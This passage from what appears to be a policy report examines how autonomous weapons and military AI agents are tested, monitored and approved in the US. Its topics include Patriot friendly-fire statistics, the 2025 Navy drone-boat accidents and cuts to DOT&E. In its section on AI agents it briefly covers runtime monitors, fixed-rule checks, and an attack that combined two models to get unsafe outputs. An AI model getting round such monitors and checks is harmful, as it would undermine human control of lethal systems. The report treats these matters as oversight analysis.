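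Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, apparently believing it was an enemy missile site.

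The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the region, and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The board estimated that this gave the units millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even very unlikely failures to cause deaths. If the true number was 2 million, the two shootdowns, which killed three people, amount to one failure per million observations. Before the war, testers would have needed 3 million observations without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that.

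A percentage can easily hide how many errors to expect. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, defended the system's record. Coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April, and he said Patriot had not engaged around 99.8 per cent of them. The correct figure was higher, since two engagements in 15,800 sorties leaves 99.99 per cent. But a commander would have learned more from the expected number of shootdowns in a month of war.

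The board also calculated that friendly aircraft flew about 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its alarms would be false. Crews had learned to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but much less sense when friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Even nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

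The shootdowns had causes besides heavy exposure. The radio system that Patriot used to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the board wrote that many training exercises had already shown this. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A better response to those earlier tests might have saved more lives than another million trials. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other air defences, so they could not easily check what they saw. The board recommended repairing the identification system, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and giving operators more control.

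### Failures that happen together

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. But drones of one type share software, parts and often a radio network, so one fault or condition can make many of them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

If each of 1,000 weapons has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, an average of one fails each day. There is a 37 per cent chance that none fails and less than a 0.1 per cent chance that more than five do. Suppose instead that the only possible fault is one they all share, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing on a given day and makes all 1,000 fail when it does. The average is still one failure a day, but the whole fleet works on 999 days out of 1,000 and fails on the other.

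A commander can plan for one broken drone a day by keeping spares. The shared fault would probably stay hidden for months, yet the chance of at least one complete failure within a year is about 31 per cent. A fault that makes the drones crash leaves the force without its weapons for a day, but one that makes them mistake buses for troop carriers may cause a thousand unintended engagements before anyone can stop them.

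Adding more drones to a test hardly helps testers find a fault they all share. If testers launch all 1,000 drones on the same day, they get 1,000 trials of the separate faults but only one trial of the shared fault. To show that complete failures happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 days of testing without one, which is more than eight years.

Most tests fall between these extremes. Suppose testers run their 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, and results within a session are slightly correlated because the drones share the same weather, targets and software version. With a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of trials by 1 + (29 × 0.1), or 3.9. The 300 trials therefore provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to almost 4. If no trial fails,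 the testers cannot measure the correlation from their results and have to guess it.

A force can reduce the danger of many drones failing together by buying different software from different suppliers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses this precaution because fleets built on one or two AI models can fail for the same reason. But variety creates the integration and training problems that make commanders want one or two standard drones. It also doesn't protect against a fault in something the drones still share, such as a map or a satellite network.

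### Encounters between machines

Some failures can happen only when there are at least two machines. A group of n machines contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 machines and 499,500 for 1,000. A group with 50 times as many machines therefore has more than 2,600 times as many pairs.

Testers don't have to try every pair, since two drones of the same type should behave much like any other two. The number of pairs still matters because each one gives a rare interaction another chance to occur. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful encounter on a given day, a trial with 20 machines would run for 14 years on average before the first one. A fleet of 1,000 would average one every two days. These figures exaggerate the contrast for a fleet spread over a long front, where most pairs never meet, but not for a swarm sent into one valley. Some accidents require three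 machines, and a fleet of 1,000 contains more than 166 million possible groups of three.

Encounters with an enemy's fleet are harder to test, because testers can't rehearse them with the enemy's machines and current software. Flying captured drones and building imitations from intelligence helps testers predict speed, sensors and radio signals, but helps less with software that the enemy keeps secret and may change next week.

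Two fleets could also interact in ways that neither side designed. One side's drones might attack anything that fires on them, while the other's fire on anything that approaches within 500 metres. Each rule could pass its own side's tests. If the fleets patrol opposite sides of a ceasefire line and a gust of wind carries one drone too close, they could start fighting before any officer had decided to.

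The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations a weapon will meet, but an enemy can choose those situations. A flaw that appears in one in 10,000 random situations can appear in every engagement once an enemy discovers its trigger, such as a particular pattern of paint on a roof. Self-driving car engineers can state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car and then sample from those conditions. Richard and colleagues consider this a promising model for military software but accept that a contested battlefield is much harder to specify.

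### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

American trials off California in 2025 produced both shared failures and accidents between vessels. The boats could steer themselves but carried no live ammunition, so the trials did not yet test autonomous weapons, only autonomous vehicles.

In May the Navy was launching 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and went into idle. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (Holliday and colleagues, 2025) reported that personnel worked until nine the next morning towing boats to shore. Idling is a sensible response to a fault in a single boat on open water, but many boats idling at once became a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report that people could die unless someone corrected the software configuration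 at once.

On 23 June an unmanned boat capsized the vessel that was towing it out of harbour. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quoted the Navy's preliminary finding that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command". According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat's autonomy software, made by L3Harris, from switching on. The software was supposed to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was tied to the towboat. It sped up, swerved across the towboat's path and overturned it, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, and another captain steered his own vessel between them.

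The 80-metre rule would probably have worked well in a trial with nothing attached to the boat. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats prominently display their current mode. The rival software companies were also to share safety lessons.

The July collision, which led the Defense Innovation Unit to pause its contract with L3Harris, involved boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit its side and vaulted over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human error caused both this accident and the capsizing. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision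 off California* (2025) described the crash as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

The August satellite failure that left two dozen boats adrift was another common-cause failure, this time in a service the Navy did not control. Intermittent connection problems had already disrupted other tests in the preceding weeks, according to Navy documents described in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

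A long series of trials with one boat at a time could have missed most of these problems. The capsizing and the collision each needed a second vessel, and the other two incidents were serious because many boats stopped at once. The four incidents are too few to give an accident rate, and the published accounts do not include how many hours the boats ran without trouble. The incidents can also be read as a success for testing, since the Navy found the faults before it put ammunition on board.

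### Coordinating software that changes after the test

A missile's software normally stays the same until somebody updates it, but AI agents that plan operations and assign tasks can store memories, choose their own sources of information and pass work to other agents. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing when it announced Agent Network in June 2026, in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

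Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support a promise like that. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight in total and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers usually assume | What can go wrong with AI agents |
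|---|---|
| They can divide the system's behaviour into types and sample each one | An agent invents new sequences of actions |
| They know what information it will receive | It decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| It will stay connected to the same systems | Staff or software add tools and agents after the test |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Small variations build up over a long task |
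| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Stored memories alter its behaviour under the same version number |
| Its objective is fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work separately will work together | One agent's unpredictable output becomes another's input |
| A person can understand it and intervene in time | It works too fast, or too obscurely, for the person to keep up |

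In one example, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted the agent's actions by type would put both under "reassignment" and might check only the harmless one.

Testing each agent separately is not enough either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time alone. They also report that the number of tests needed for full coverage grows exponentially with the number of agents. Measuring the whole team directly is also difficult because results vary between runs. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this ordinary variation.

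They conclude that testers cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe to command a fleet", but could support several narrower ones if the methods mature. Testers could show that an agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions, such as assigning surveillance drones within one area. They could show that evaluators can recognise a dangerous plan from its steps, even when the final answer looks fine. A separate program could check each high-consequence action against fixed rules and block, for example, any attack order outside an approved boundary. Testers could also measure how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task.

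The fixed rules seem the most useful of these for a large fleet, because one check can cover every order the software sends, however the agent arrived at it. But they work only for limits that engineers can write down precisely. A program can compare coordinates with a boundary, but "avoid excessive harm to civilians" is much harder to turn into code.

The study has considerable limits, most of which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. They reasoned from the properties of AI agents and descriptions of test methods, and did not test a military system. They left the last assumption, about human supervision, out of their proposed solutions because it requires experiments with people. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. The study also covers command software rather than weapons. A drone that runs a fixed recognition program without memory would break far fewer of the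 eight assumptions, though it might still receive orders from software that breaks them all.

### Simulation

Simulation is the obvious way to get enough trials, because a computer can run 30,000 simulated engagements overnight. Engineers can also use it to study rare dangers by making them common in the simulator, then reducing their weight in the results to match how often they occur in reality.

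Testers might put an ambulance in half of the simulated engagements and find that the weapon attacks it 2 per cent of the time. If ambulances appear in one real engagement out of 10,000, the weapon would attack an ambulance in two engagements per million. If they appear in one out of 100, it would do so in 200 per million. The simulator measured the 2 per cent well, but the real rate of attacks also depends on how often ambulances appear, which somebody had to estimate without the simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that a poor choice of situations to simulate can also make the result less certain.

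Mass simulation also needs an automatic way to score harm, because people can't review every run. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that a commander approve the measures of harm beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards. It assumes that adequate measures already exist, though finding them is arguably the hardest part. Its method gives more weight to measures that vary between situations, so casualties that stayed high in every scenario would count for less. That can make sense for choosing between plans, but it would be a dangerous way to decide whether a weapon is acceptable.

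A simulation also has to be checked against real trials, which can be slow to come, as they were for Patriot. In 2010 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, could not determine how well Patriot performed against aircraft and drones because the project office had not run the necessary simulations. In 2017 DOT&E was still asking for a flight test against a radar-homing missile to check the simulations. Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for this kind of missile in 2003.

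The rule of three uses only the trial results, but simulation, mathematical checks of the software and experience with similar weapons are also evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to combine such evidence with road tests of self-driving cars, and the same reasoning works for weapons. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a weapon has no dangerous design fault, and think such a fault would cause a mistake in 1 per cent of engagements. After 300 faultless trials, they can be 99.5 per cent sure that the fault is absent.

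This is a large gain from a modest test, but it depends on the fault being fairly easy to trigger. If the fault would cause a mistake only once in 10,000 engagements, the same 300 trials reduce the engineers' doubt only from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. The 2020 paper makes the related point that past experience cannot distinguish systems without design faults from systems whose faults very rarely cause a failure. Prior evidence is therefore a good reason to shorten tests for common faults, but not for the rare faults that matter most in a large fleet.

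### Staged fielding

A military can also field its weapons in stages and treat each stage as a test for the next. If none of the first 1,000 engagements is unintended, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. A second stage could then be expected to produce up to 30 unintended engagements if it has 10,000 in total, or up to six if it has 2,000. The plausible number of unintended engagements in a new stage is up to about three times the ratio of its size to that of the previous stage. Commanders can expand quickly and accept a greater risk, or double the number of engagements at each stage and take four more stages to pass 10,000.

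Drug regulators use a similar approach because some side effects appear only after a medicine is on sale. But unlike a drug company, a military faces an opponent who studies the first weapons it deploys. The early stages may reveal little about later ones if they take place on a quiet front or before the enemy has captured a drone. A country under attack may also decide that more people would die because of the delay than in the accidents it would prevent.

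Deploying in stages is particularly useful against faulty updates. If a force of 10,000 drones first installs a new version on 1,000 of them, a fault in that version cannot reach the other 9,000. Running two versions at once for a while adds work for the people who maintain and coordinate the drones. The delay must also be long enough for the fault to appear, which could take months if the trial starts in July and only snow triggers the fault.

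### Monitoring in service

Staged fielding works only if somebody notices the mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no harm to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. With a drone that destroys itself on impact, there may be nobody in a position to look. If a force would discover only one in five unintended engagements, 300 engagements with no known mistakes provide only as much evidence as 60 in which every mistake would be discovered, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

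Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for deliberate checks. Guidance for drug regulators advises against using spontaneous reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Soldiers have even less reason than doctors to report an error, particularly one that nobody else saw. A force would get better figures by filming a random sample of attacks with a second drone and having people outside the unit review the footage.

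Monitoring can also detect changes in behaviour before they cause an accident. The Defense Science Board (2016) recommended designing autonomous systems so that people can tell, during use, whether a system is still operating within its competence. For AI agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed the tests, giving it a sample of the same live inputs and comparing its decisions with those of the agent in service. A large difference would trigger a new review, though they concede that nobody yet knows how large it should be. If the threshold is too low, harmless variation will repeatedly ground the fleet. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, it can miss a slow deterioration.

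Frequent software updates create a further problem because results describe only the version that produced them. A fleet that makes 1,000 engagements a day needs 30 days to collect the 30,000 faultless results that would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If engineers change the software every two weeks, the fleet collects only 14,000 results for each version, enough to support a claim of less than about one in 4,700. Richard and colleagues point to a partial answer in the regulation of medical devices, where American regulators can approve a limited range of changes in advance. A force that did the same could keep most of its evidence after correcting a map, but would have to start counting again after retraining the software that recognises targets.

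## Who tests and approves weapons fielded in large numbers

In the United States, three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before troops use it in operations. Testers have to try it in realistic conditions, and lawyers have to check that troops could use it lawfully. These checks apply to a type of weapon, so the Pentagon can approve a drone once and then buy 20 of them or 200,000.

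Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut most of the civilian staff who oversee operational testing, in which ordinary users test weapons under realistic combat conditions. It has also pressed officials to approve drones and defences against them much faster.

### From the laboratory to the fleet

When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it did not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as laboratory research, pre-prototypes and field experiments. Engineers therefore don't need senior approval under the directive to try out an experimental weapon that selects its own targets.

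The first senior review comes before formal development. In a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a finished product. In smaller programmes, it starts after a preliminary design review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgment and limits the danger to anything that isn't a target. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. The officials also want a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

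Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the Department of Defense no longer accepts plans alone. It requires adequate operator training, a finished legal review, and results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not work as intended.

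The directive requires officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Officials can hardly judge what is acceptable without knowing how many weapons the force will use.

Outsiders don't know how often these reviews happen. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed one. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, officials replied they could not comment on specific weapons.

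### Exemptions and waivers

The reviews may be rare because the directive exempts several kinds of weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which probably include most of the armed drones the Pentagon is buying now, don't need senior review. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without striking it are exempt too.

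Weapons that target equipment can also kill the people inside it. Breaking Defense gives the Patriot missile system as an example of an exempt weapon, and Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. A supervised weapon can now defend a base from another location over a network, and it can defend uncrewed vehicles as well as crewed ones. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could be read broadly. If a supply robot came near enemy tanks, it could fire on them to protect itself, although no senior official had reviewed the weapon. A force with 100,000 uncrewed vehicles could apply this exemption to the defense of any of them, so it becomes more important as fleets grow.

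The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define urgency or put a time limit on waivers. Weapons with a waiver, like exempt weapons, must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, but the senior officials don't have to confirm that they do.

Congress now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The law is reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice has to explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. But it may still arrive after the weapons do. In a programme the size of Drone Dominance, a waiver could cover a whole month's deliveries, about 14,000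 drones, before Congress heard about it.

### Prototypes bought in quantity

If the Army buys 2,000 target-selecting drones as prototypes, soldiers can use them in tests, exercises and experiments without the fielding review. The Army needs the review before a unit can take them on operations, because the directive's definition of fielding covers prototypes and rapid purchases as well as ordinary programmes.

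The directive requires both reviews when the Pentagon intends to develop a weapon and then field it. If a company has already developed a drone with its own money, the fielding review may be the only one. In that case, no senior official will have examined the design while it was still cheap to change.

A large purchase also puts pressure on the reviewers to approve the weapon, although they can still refuse. Little is lost if they refuse to field 20 prototypes. By the time they consider 2,000 drones, the Army has paid for them, trained units to use them and perhaps written a war plan that depends on them.

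### Software updates after approval

A senior approval covers later versions of a weapon unless their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. A weapon changed beyond the scope of its approval needs both senior reviews again.

Smaller changes still require testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers must show that an update hasn't weakened critical safety features. If the update adds a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without a radio link, testers have to examine how the weapon behaves in that state. If it changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system. The Pentagon's operational test office, which has lost most of its civilian staff, directs much of this work.

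The table applies these rules to some invented cases. The answers are uncertain because the directive doesn't define "substantially".

| Change | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| Engineers correct a map of the same area | A check that safety features still work |
| Engineers retrain the recognition software after the enemy changes its camouflage | New tests, and a senior review if the algorithm or the countermeasures differ substantially |
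| Engineers add pick-up trucks to a target list that contained only tanks | Probably a new senior review |
| A commander moves the drones from a desert to a city without changing the software | Probably a new senior review |
| An update lets a semi-autonomous drone select its own targets | A senior review, because the drone becomes an autonomous weapon |

The last case matters for a large fleet because a single update could turn 10,000 semi-autonomous drones, none of which had needed senior review, into autonomous weapons. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without approval.

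Reviewers have to compare a new version with the one they approved, not with last month's. If engineers update a drone every two weeks, 26 small changes in a year could add up to a substantial one. Under the directive, the service or agency that owns the weapon makes the first judgment about whether they have. A working group of policy officials, testers and lawyers can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the owner asks.

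Officials could reduce this uncertainty by stating in each approval which changes it covers, as American regulators can for medical devices. A reasonable rule for a large fleet would require a new review whenever an update replaces the software that recognises targets, or changes what the weapon may attack or where. The rule would delay some useful updates, particularly when an enemy changes its camouflage every month, so officials would need a faster review for urgent cases.

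Newer rules add some protection against careless updates. Instructions that took effect on 8 September 2026 require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They cover Pentagon software in general and were not written specifically for weapons. Troops may also reject an update they don't trust. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

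### NSPM-11 and the revised directive

In June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, but no revised directive had appeared in public by 5 December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders can examine only the 2023 version until the Pentagon publishes a revision.

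Trump gave few details about what the update should contain. He wants it to keep up with fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy, which has competing aims. Officials are to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also to ensure through rigorous testing that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which is a demanding standard for thousands of drones that may lose their radio links. Trump did not say whether the Pentagon should keep its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

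Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone maker could then no longer send new software to a whole fleet without that approval.

An annual policy review suits the technology better than the old ten-year cycle. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Republican senator Mike Rounds complained that a policy can be outdated six months after officials write it. But if the rules change every year, a weapon could pass its first senior review under one version and face its second under another. Officials could also use each policy review to loosen the rules, not only to improve them.

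Horowitz is not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His confidence is reasonable for faults that endanger the troops, since soldiers soon stop using a drone that crashes on them. They have less reason to notice, or report, a drone that sometimes attacks the wrong people far away. Horowitz would also like Congress to pass a law on the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would do part of this by turning some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. It is unclear whether the final bill will include these provisions.

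### Cuts to the operational testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to check weapons independently of the services that buy them. By law, the office approves test plans and reports results for any programme expected to cost more than $525 million in research and development or $3 billion in purchases, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025).

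A programme can buy enormous numbers of cheap weapons and stay below these thresholds. At Drone Dominance's average price, the Pentagon could buy about a million drones for $3 billion. DOT&E can also choose to oversee smaller programmes, but it now has far fewer staff to do so.

Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Anonymous sources told Defense News that another reason was that senior leaders resented the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project.

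The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

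The office therefore went from two or three programmes for each civilian employee to almost six. These averages are rough, since they include administrators and leave out military staff. The people who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which is especially important for testing drones that an enemy will try to jam. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

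The assessors also worried about the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this as a risk and did not report finding a service that had done it.

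The directive requires realistic tests of every autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route a service chooses and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. A service that used the middle tier would still have to test its drones, but it might avoid having the tests checked by anyone outside the service. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes. In another report, GAO recommended that programmes on the fast routes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon agreed, and that it planned to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the costliest middle-tier programmes.

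By August 2026 DOT&E had moved its public reports behind a login that only works with a Defense Department identity card, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since a model can read decades of reports in minutes. But Congress and the public learned about the missing Patriot tests from these same reports, and the department could have withheld only the sensitive passages.

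Future tests may also be less independent. Project Agincourt, Hegseth's plan for building the Autonomous Warfare Command, appears to give developmental testing to the office that coordinates the purchase of uncrewed systems. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The senators who proposed a separate robotic command would also let it run its own operational tests. People who will fight with a weapon know what combat demands and have good reasons to want it to work, but they may also be under orders to field it by a certain date, which is why Congress wanted a separate testing office.

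### Legal reviews

A weapons review assesses whether troops could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires every country that has joined the protocol to conduct one whenever it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The article doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what evidence they need, and governments don't have to publish the result.

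The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether newly bought or modified. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to cover legal reviews in its reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Lawyers can assess a rifle largely from its design, but to assess a weapon that selects its own targets, they need evidence from testers of how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what conditions. If the tests were few or unrealistic, even a careful lawyer can do little more than point this out.

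### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of the equipment that American forces use against hostile drones. It requires officials to treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes several shortcuts. Officials are to use earlier approvals and test data when they make comparable decisions. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials can issue an interim approval so operators can use the equipment while the longer-term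 paperwork continues. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, ExecutiveGov reports. If officials haven't answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the defense secretary's office. A corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. It also requires completed legal reviews to go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

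Hegseth is trying to correct a real imbalance. An official who approves a dangerous weapon may lose their career, while one who leaves a request unanswered for a year rarely suffers any consequences. But refusing a request now brings extra paperwork and attention from superiors, so an official with doubts may find it easier to approve.

Sharing test results saves time because bases don't repeat each other's reviews, but this also lets mistakes spread. If ten bases each reviewed a jammer, one might discover that it interferes with aircraft, but if nine rely on the first base's review, an error in that review reaches all ten. The exception for material changes helps only if someone recognises that a base beside an airport differs materially from a desert test range.

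The memorandum covers only defences against drones, and many of these defences detect or jam drones without selecting anything to shoot at. Hegseth did not change the rules on when troops may use this equipment. The four procedures he targeted concern computer networks, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review, not the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. But a supervised weapon that automatically shoots down drones attacking a base would usually be exempt from senior review anyway, so Hegseth has shortened most of the checks that still apply to it.

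An incident in Texas in February 2026 illustrates why some approvals take time, although people, not an autonomous weapon, chose the targets. Border officers used a laser lent by the Pentagon to shoot at what they thought were drug cartels' drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The targets were metallic party balloons. Nobody had coordinated the operation with the aviation regulator, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

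### Ukraine's two-week approvals

Ukraine approves weapons much faster. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. The government is fighting for the country's survival, and most of its drones are so cheap that troops can throw away a bad model. When Steckler asked about the risk of fielding technology that fails, one soldier said they didn't care, because they would stop using it.

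Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it by treaty, which is not true of the United States. It is unclear how much of the two weeks the legal review takes. For a piloted drone carrying an ordinary grenade, the lawyers may have little to do, since the weapon does nothing that existing weapons don't. A drone that selects its own targets would raise more difficult questions, and two weeks is hardly enough to collect the evidence to answer them.

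The soldier's answer also fits piloted and semi-autonomous drones better than autonomous ones. When a piloted drone fails, it usually crashes or misses, and the crew finds out at once. An autonomous drone can fail by attacking a civilian car, perhaps without anyone seeing it. Troops can still stop using that model afterwards, but they may already have launched thousands.

### The costs of delay and of failure

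Hegseth made the general case for speed in July 2025, when he gave weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm drones. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote, according to FLYING's *Hegseth Orders Pentagon Drone Surge*. His argument has some historical support. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths.

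People have also died because weapons were fielded too quickly. Steckler's examples include the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam, where it often failed when marines used it in combat. In the Second World War, the United States lost more of its hurriedly produced B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy. Replicator's Switchblade drones reached troops quickly by Pentagon standards, but limited early testing had left them unprepared for Russian jamming, and they performed poorly in Ukraine.

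The examples on both sides mostly concern equipment that failed its own users, so they offer little evidence about harm to civilians. The case for speed is weaker when civilians bear the risk, because they have no say in accepting it. The argument about delay also depends on whether a country is at war. Each week of testing may lead to more Ukrainian deaths, but a drone that the United States is stockpiling for a possible war with China could spend that week on a test range instead of in a warehouse. An American commander might answer that deterrence works only if the weapons are ready before the war, but that is a good reason to start testing early.

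In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing rather than eliminate it. He thinks trials by the troops who use them may be enough for cheap systems with narrow capabilities, but that more complex systems need closer scrutiny. He would also give the testing teams more resources and hire specialists to attack autonomous weapons as an enemy would, for instance by fooling their sensors or corrupting their training data.

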